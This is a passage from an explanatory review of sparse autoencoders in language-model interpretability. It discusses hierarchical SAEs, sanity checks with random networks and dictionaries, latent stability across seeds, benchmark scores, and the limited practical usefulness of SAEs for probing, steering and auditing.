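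One latent fires on a fifth of all tokens and has no clear meaning. Many narrower latents never fire without it, so by this rule it would be the parent of all of them. Another latent fires on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". One of its apparent children fires on "Monday", which makes sense, but another fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent is weakly active on those words too, so the pair satisfies the rule even though the concepts are unrelated.

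Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the parent's direction must help to represent the child's concept. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child fires, and take the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the child's true direction. A pair's score is

$$\min\big(d_c^*\cdot d_c,\; d_c^*\cdot d_p\big),$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of child and parent. The score is high only if both point towards the concept. The time latent does well with "Monday" and poorly with the political latent.

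The direction test isn't sufficient either. A latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", matches the Monday probe better than the time latent does, but its firing pattern shows that it isn't a parent of Monday. Checking both direction and firing pattern would also be useful for Peng and colleagues' hierarchies.

The Tree SAE builds both conditions into training. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only when that parent does. The loss trains each level, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the input, as in a Matryoshka SAE. Cao and colleagues prove in a simplified case that this combination favours parents that point towards their children's concepts. It also allows a less useful outcome, in which the parent learns the child's concept itself.

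To test the result, they sampled 100 parents from each SAE and checked whether parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the child's probe direction. Many more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka SAEs and did about as well on absorption. But they had more dead latents, and some of their assigned pairs failed the test.

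The comparison is not fully independent, because it measures the two properties that Tree SAE training encourages. During training, the SAE moves dead latents to parents whose inputs have a large accumulated reconstruction error, regardless of what either latent means. Each moved latent then learns something useful about the inputs on which its new parent fires. Because the link is made before the child learns its content, a different sequence of assignments might have produced another tree.

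### Does the hierarchy belong to the model?

The architecture of a gated SAE prevents child features from firing without their parents. That pattern would appear whatever the language model was like, so it isn't a discovery about the model. The same doubt applies to the number of levels. In tests of Matryoshka SAEs with three, five and ten nested dictionaries, the researchers chose five as a compromise, because fewer levels gave better predictions but more absorption.

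The joint-training methods strengthen the doubt about whether the features are canonical. Levinson reports that latents fire together less often, with a modest loss of reconstruction quality, and Zhao and colleagues make latents much more alike without a visible loss. If both results hold up, good reconstruction does little to determine how much structure the latents share, and the designer can increase or decrease it. But the two studies use different models and measures, and nobody has applied both penalties to the same activations.

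The best evidence that a hierarchy comes from the model concerns first letters. The model uses a word's first letter in its answers, and the absorption test detects first letters with a probe instead of an SAE. When a Matryoshka SAE keeps a "starts with S" latent that also fires on "short", it recovers a feature that the test defines without using an SAE.

However, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other SAEs at finding known features in language models trained only on chess or Othello, where researchers know many of the relevant features from the state of the board. Song and colleagues also found that Matryoshka SAEs agreed much less across seeds than TopK SAEs did. One might expect more agreement if nesting recovered the model's own hierarchy.

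Synthetic data could separate the two explanations. Plascencia puts the parent–child structure in the data and leaves the SAE unstructured, whereas the methods in this section put structure in the SAE. A complete experiment would combine both kinds of data with both kinds of SAE:

| | Ordinary SAE | Hierarchical SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Data with a hierarchy | Does it find the parents? | Does it find them more often? |
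| Data without one | How many pairs appear by chance? | How many pairs does the architecture create? |

The Matryoshka study compared an ordinary SAE with a Matryoshka SAE on data with a small tree of 20 features. The ordinary SAE lost parent features to absorption, and the Matryoshka SAE recovered them. The study did not run a matching test on data without a tree, where it would be easiest to see whether the Matryoshka SAE imposes a hierarchy.

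Researchers could run a similar control for real models. They could take the decoder directions and firing rates of a trained SAE, generate artificial activations in which every latent fires independently, and train a hierarchical SAE on them. These activations would have realistic directions but no parents or children. If the hierarchical SAE found almost as many convincing parent-child pairs in them as it does in the real activations, most of its hierarchy would come from the architecture.

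Another approach is to test a parent latent on children left out of the SAE's training text. Zhang and colleagues did something similar when they fixed their measure of absorption before applying it to new families of nouns. For dogs, researchers could remove every mention of corgis from the SAE's training text but not from the language model's. If "dog" is a feature of the model, the SAE's dog latent should fire on corgis about as strongly as on other breeds, and removing its direction should harm the model's predictions about corgis in the same way. If the latent only summarizes the breeds in its training text, it should do worse on corgis than on those breeds.

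## What interpretability scores and practical tasks can show

A clear description of a latent is the most common evidence that an SAE has found something real in a model. If this evidence is good, latents should not have clear descriptions when there is nothing to find. Researchers have tested this by randomising the language model and by randomising the dictionary.

### Readable latents from random networks

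In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. One version had Pythia's weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token. As a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the vectors did not identify the token.

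A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the descriptions were tested by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Two latents from each of eight layers of the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, whereas control latents from the early layers scored between 0.46 and 0.57. Reconstruction quality also differed little between the trained and random versions. But the random versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that latents from a trained one-layer model are more interpretable than those from a random one.

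The latents from random networks are readable because most of them fire on a single word or part of a word. One fires on "trainers", whether the text is about people or shoes. Another fires on "Stark" in "Tony Stark", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Starkville". A random network can't know what these words mean, but it starts from the same vector each time a token occurs, and much of that information survives the random layers. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

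$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which has new directions but the same sparse code. In toy experiments, passing data through a small random network also made it easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects matters more in a real transformer.

The scores miss a difference in how widely each latent's activation is spread over different tokens. In the trained model, this spread increased with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in the random versions it stayed low. Some latents in the trained model cover many tokens and still have accurate descriptions, such as one for death, mourning and memorials, whose description scored 0.87. In the random networks, latents that covered more tokens tended to score worse. The average score can therefore be higher for an SAE full of single-word latents than for one with more abstract latents.

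Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is not enough to show that the latents reflect what the model has learned. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They mention earlier work on chess as an exception, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones, perhaps because useful chess concepts are not sparse in the record of moves in the way that words are sparse in text.

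Checking whether latents reappear across seeds separates trained from random networks better than interpretability scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from their random GPT-2 could still get high interpretability scores, although few of them reappeared across seeds. This is a little surprising, since latents that respond to a single word should be easy to find again. One possible reason is that GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had only 16,384 latents, so each run may have grouped the tokens differently.

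### Random dictionaries for a trained network

The strongest test of random dictionaries so far is in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language model unchanged and limited what the SAE could learn. In one version, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In another, the encoder weights stayed random and only the thresholds and the decoder learned. A third, "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

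The main comparison used BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives averages over three seeds. Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier recognises a concept from the one or five most relevant latents. The editing score comes from RAVEL, the benchmark that Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues drew on for their Tokyo and Paris experiment.

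| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Latents from the soft-frozen SAE were also nearly as easy to describe as those from the trained one, with an average score of 0.88 compared with 0.90. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

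The paper's statistical tests are less favourable to the restricted SAEs than its abstract, which states that they "match" fully trained ones. Each measure had 30 comparisons across two models, three layers and two types of SAE. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for single-latent probing and 20 for editing.

The editing scores also need a baseline of 0.5 rather than zero. RAVEL averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first measure, 1 on the second and 0.5 overall. The trained SAE is 0.22 above this baseline and the SAE with random directions only 0.05. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The edits barely worked in those cases, so the similar scores are not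 evidence that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones.

The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained one at editing in the middle layer of Gemma, but it is much less random than it sounds. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction $r$, at right angles to a feature's direction $v$. The direction $0.8r + 0.6v$ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$, which the limit allows, and 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a similarity of about 0.02 with the feature. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a lot about a feature, though it can't point straight at it. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered explained variance from 0.785 to 0.691 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

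The random decoder is the cleaner control, and its probing results are the most relevant to uniqueness. When its directions were drawn evenly from the whole space, single-latent accuracy was 0.669, with a standard deviation of only 0.010 between seeds. Two such dictionaries would have almost the same probing accuracy, even though none of their directions would match at the usual threshold. This is possible because the encoder still learns when each latent should fire, and with 73,728 latents, almost any common concept will be tracked by at least one. Good probing accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses a dictionary's directions.

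### Descriptions of stable and unstable latents

Within a trained model, descriptions carry some information about whether a latent will reappear. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran SAEBench's interpretability test on one of their GPT-2 SAEs, stable latents were about 4.5 times as likely as unstable ones to get a perfect score.

The SAEs in this comparison had about five stable latents for every unstable one, so the ratio among latents with perfect scores should be about 23 to one. A perfect score is good evidence that a latent is stable rather than unstable, though these ratios exclude the 38% of latents that fall between the two groups. Stable latents also fire more often, and the comparison doesn't control for frequency.

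Descriptions of unstable latents mention "substring" more often than those of stable latents (38.9% compared with 11.3%) and "phrase" less often (4.1% compared with 32.0%). A typical unstable latent fires on words containing "cran", such as "cranberries" and "cranium", while a typical stable one fires on "no longer" and similar expressions. These rates change most among the least stable latents. For latents that reappear in 5 to 10% of runs, 20.9% of descriptions mention "substring" and 20.5% mention "phrase".

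In another test, GPT-5 read 50 descriptions from each group, with the groups labelled only 0 and 1, and then sorted 100 new descriptions with 88% accuracy. Checking only for the word "substring" would give about 64%, so GPT-5 must have used other clues. The researchers treat this as supporting evidence only, because it depends on one model and one prompt. The task was also easier than the one a user would face, because it left out the latents that reappear in some runs but not others.

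These results do not show that a readable latent is a unit of the model. The first-letter experiments showed that GPT-style models use spelling, so a latent for "cran" may describe something real that each SAE divides up differently.

### What SAEBench measures

SAEBench was created because reconstruction and readability are weak evidence of whether an SAE is useful. It measures both, along with absorption (using the first-letter test), editing (using RAVEL) and probing for properties such as a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the programming language of a piece of code.

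Two more tests measure disentanglement, which means keeping different concepts in different latents. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased examples in which, say, profession and gender are correlated. They then remove the latents related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising profession independently of gender. In targeted probe perturbation, they remove the latents related to one category and check whether only the classifier for that category gets worse.

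These measures don't agree on which SAE is best. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the latents that reappear most often, it did slightly better than an ordinary TopK SAE on two tests and slightly worse on two:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | SAE built from stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.269 | 0.258 |
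| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Some of these differences may be noise. In the Gemma experiments with frozen dictionaries, the single-latent probing accuracy of fully trained SAEs varied between seeds by more than the 0.017 that separates the two here. But some disagreements are larger. Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption while reconstructing slightly worse, and the soft-frozen SAEs edit facts as well as trained ones but are worse at probing. To rank SAEs on a single scale, one would have to decide how much each ability matters, which depends on what the SAE is for.

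### Why the best dictionary size depends on the question

In the earlier GPT-2 example, the smallest SAE has a single weekday latent, and a much larger SAE has one for each day. The table gives the F1 scores for detecting two concepts, assuming that every latent is perfectly accurate and all days are equally common in the text.

| Concept to detect | One "weekday" latent | Best single day latent | Five day latents together |
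|---|---|---|---|
| Any weekday | 1 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Monday | 0.25 | 1 | 0.33 |

The small dictionary is best for one question and the large one for the other, although neither contains a faulty latent. The result also depends on how many latents the test allows, since the large dictionary could detect weekdays perfectly with seven. Hierarchical SAEs are meant to avoid the choice between dictionaries by including both a parent latent and its children in one.

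Interpretability scores help little in choosing an SAE's size. Heap and colleagues trained a small SAE on Pythia-1B, with twice as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions and four active at a time. Their usual SAE had 64 times as many latents as dimensions, with 32 active. The small SAE explained much less of the variance and preserved less of the model's performance, but its latents were about as easy to describe.

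### Detecting and steering known concepts

If an SAE finds the units a model uses, one might expect its latents to help people detect concepts in the model's activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers that use SAE latents with classifiers that use the activations directly. The comparison covered 113 yes-or-no tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy.

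Latents are computed from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks. An ideal classifier with unlimited labelled examples would therefore gain nothing from the latents. An SAE could still help when good examples are scarce, because a classifier with only a few relevant latents to choose from is less likely to overfit. For this reason the tests included small data sets, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. According to the summary in the 2026 position paper by Peng and colleagues, SAE classifiers did not outperform the ordinary ones when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong.

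*AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) had a similar result with 500 concepts and Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods detected concepts better than SAEs did, including a linear classifier and asking a language model. *AxBench* also tested steering, for example by having a model answer "where should I visit today?" fluently and relevantly while mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. Telling the model to mention the bridge and training it further on suitable answers each worked better than strengthening an SAE latent. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

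These results are stronger evidence against the usefulness of SAEs than against the existence of canonical features. "Basketball player" may not be a basic unit of the model, and if it isn't, even a perfect dictionary would need to combine several latents to detect it. A linear classifier can weight every number in the activation to suit the task, and prompting works because developers train language models to follow instructions. Still, an SAE with a clean latent for every concept the model represents should have some advantage when there are few examples. The lack of such an advantage is mild evidence that the dictionaries are incomplete or distorted.

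Newer results are more mixed. Peng and colleagues cite better results for steering when researchers select the latents more carefully, and for removing concepts from image generators. They also note that SAEs can compare well when researchers account for cost.

The random seed affects practical results too. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) tested 15 SAE dictionaries by using each to steer a model trained on astronomical data, always at the same strength. All 15 did better than a random direction, which succeeded 13.4% of the time. But only two beat the difference in means, a simple method that subtracts the average activation on inputs without a property from the average on inputs with it. Changing only the seed moved the success rate by up to 18.4 percentage points, and reconstruction quality did not predict which dictionaries would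 steer well.

A comparison based on one SAE could therefore make the method look better or worse than it usually is. With stronger pushes, even the random direction succeeded up to 48% of the time, so a high success rate alone doesn't show that a latent represents the intended property.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher names a concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect or change it. They think SAEs are better suited to questions whose answer is a concept that nobody has specified. The concept can still be a familiar one. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without having guessed that surprising headlines get more clicks.

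Their first example is a method by Movva and colleagues for generating hypotheses from text. It trains an SAE on embeddings of headlines, selects the latents that best predict how many readers click, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more clicks". The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

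In the second example, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model writes poetry. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Using a method closely related to SAEs, they found units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" already active at the end of the first line. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme before writing the second line, and experiments that changed those units supported this explanation. A fine-grained dictionary was an advantage here because a broad "animal" unit would have been much less informative.

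Mistakes by the SAE do less harm in this kind of work because researchers can check the result without it. If a latent leads them to suspect that protest headlines get more clicks, they can have people or a language model label new headlines directly and test the hypothesis on those. The hypothesis can be true even if the latent misses half of the protest headlines, whereas a classifier that relied on the latent would get every one of those missed headlines wrong.

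Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider control over known concepts the more important problem, and that SAEs may yet become competitive there. Their distinction also describes a handful of influential studies and doesn't prove that SAEs will always do best at discovery.

### Which uses need reproducible units

These examples support the pragmatic view, which Leask and colleagues share, that a decomposition can be useful without being canonical. Even monitoring a model doesn't necessarily require a unique dictionary. A company could save one SAE, test one of its latents thoroughly and keep using that latent without knowing whether other SAEs would learn it too.

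The argument is weaker when a conclusion depends on what an SAE did not find. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that sorts job applications responds to signs of an applicant's religion, and looks for a latent that responds to such signs. If the relevant latent appears in half of all training runs, one SAE will miss it half of the time, but five independent SAEs will all miss it only 3% of the time. If it appears in 5% of runs, five SAEs will all miss it 77% of the time, and the auditor would need about 45 to bring that below 10%. About a tenth of the latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs reappear in 5% of runs or fewer. Other latents may cover the same subspace, so the information may not be lost, but the auditor would not find a latent with the label they are looking for.

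Researchers face a similar problem when they build on each other's work. If one laboratory explains a behaviour with latent 4,012 of its SAE, another laboratory can only extend the explanation if it can find the same feature again. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis and test what stays the same when the seed, task or model changes.

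But their proposal doesn't require individual latents to be canonical. The reproducible unit might be a subspace, or a procedure that several models carry out with different components. In some studies of circuits (groups of components that perform a task together), the procedure stayed much the same through training and across model sizes while the components changed.

Hu and colleagues also warn against inferring a unit's role from the effect of changing it. Briefly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupted their singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the singing recovered. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits. Language models can also compensate when researchers remove a component. Successful steering with a latent therefore shows that its direction affects the output, but not that the model normally uses that direction for the concept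 in the label.

The two positions may conflict less in practice than in principle. Gerasimov and colleagues needed to pool only a modest number of runs to build an SAE made mostly of stable latents, and it does about as well as an ordinary one. People who only need a useful tool would therefore lose little by using such an SAE, though it requires extra training. An auditor might lose more, because selecting the latents that recur most often removes rare ones, which may include the one that reveals a problem.
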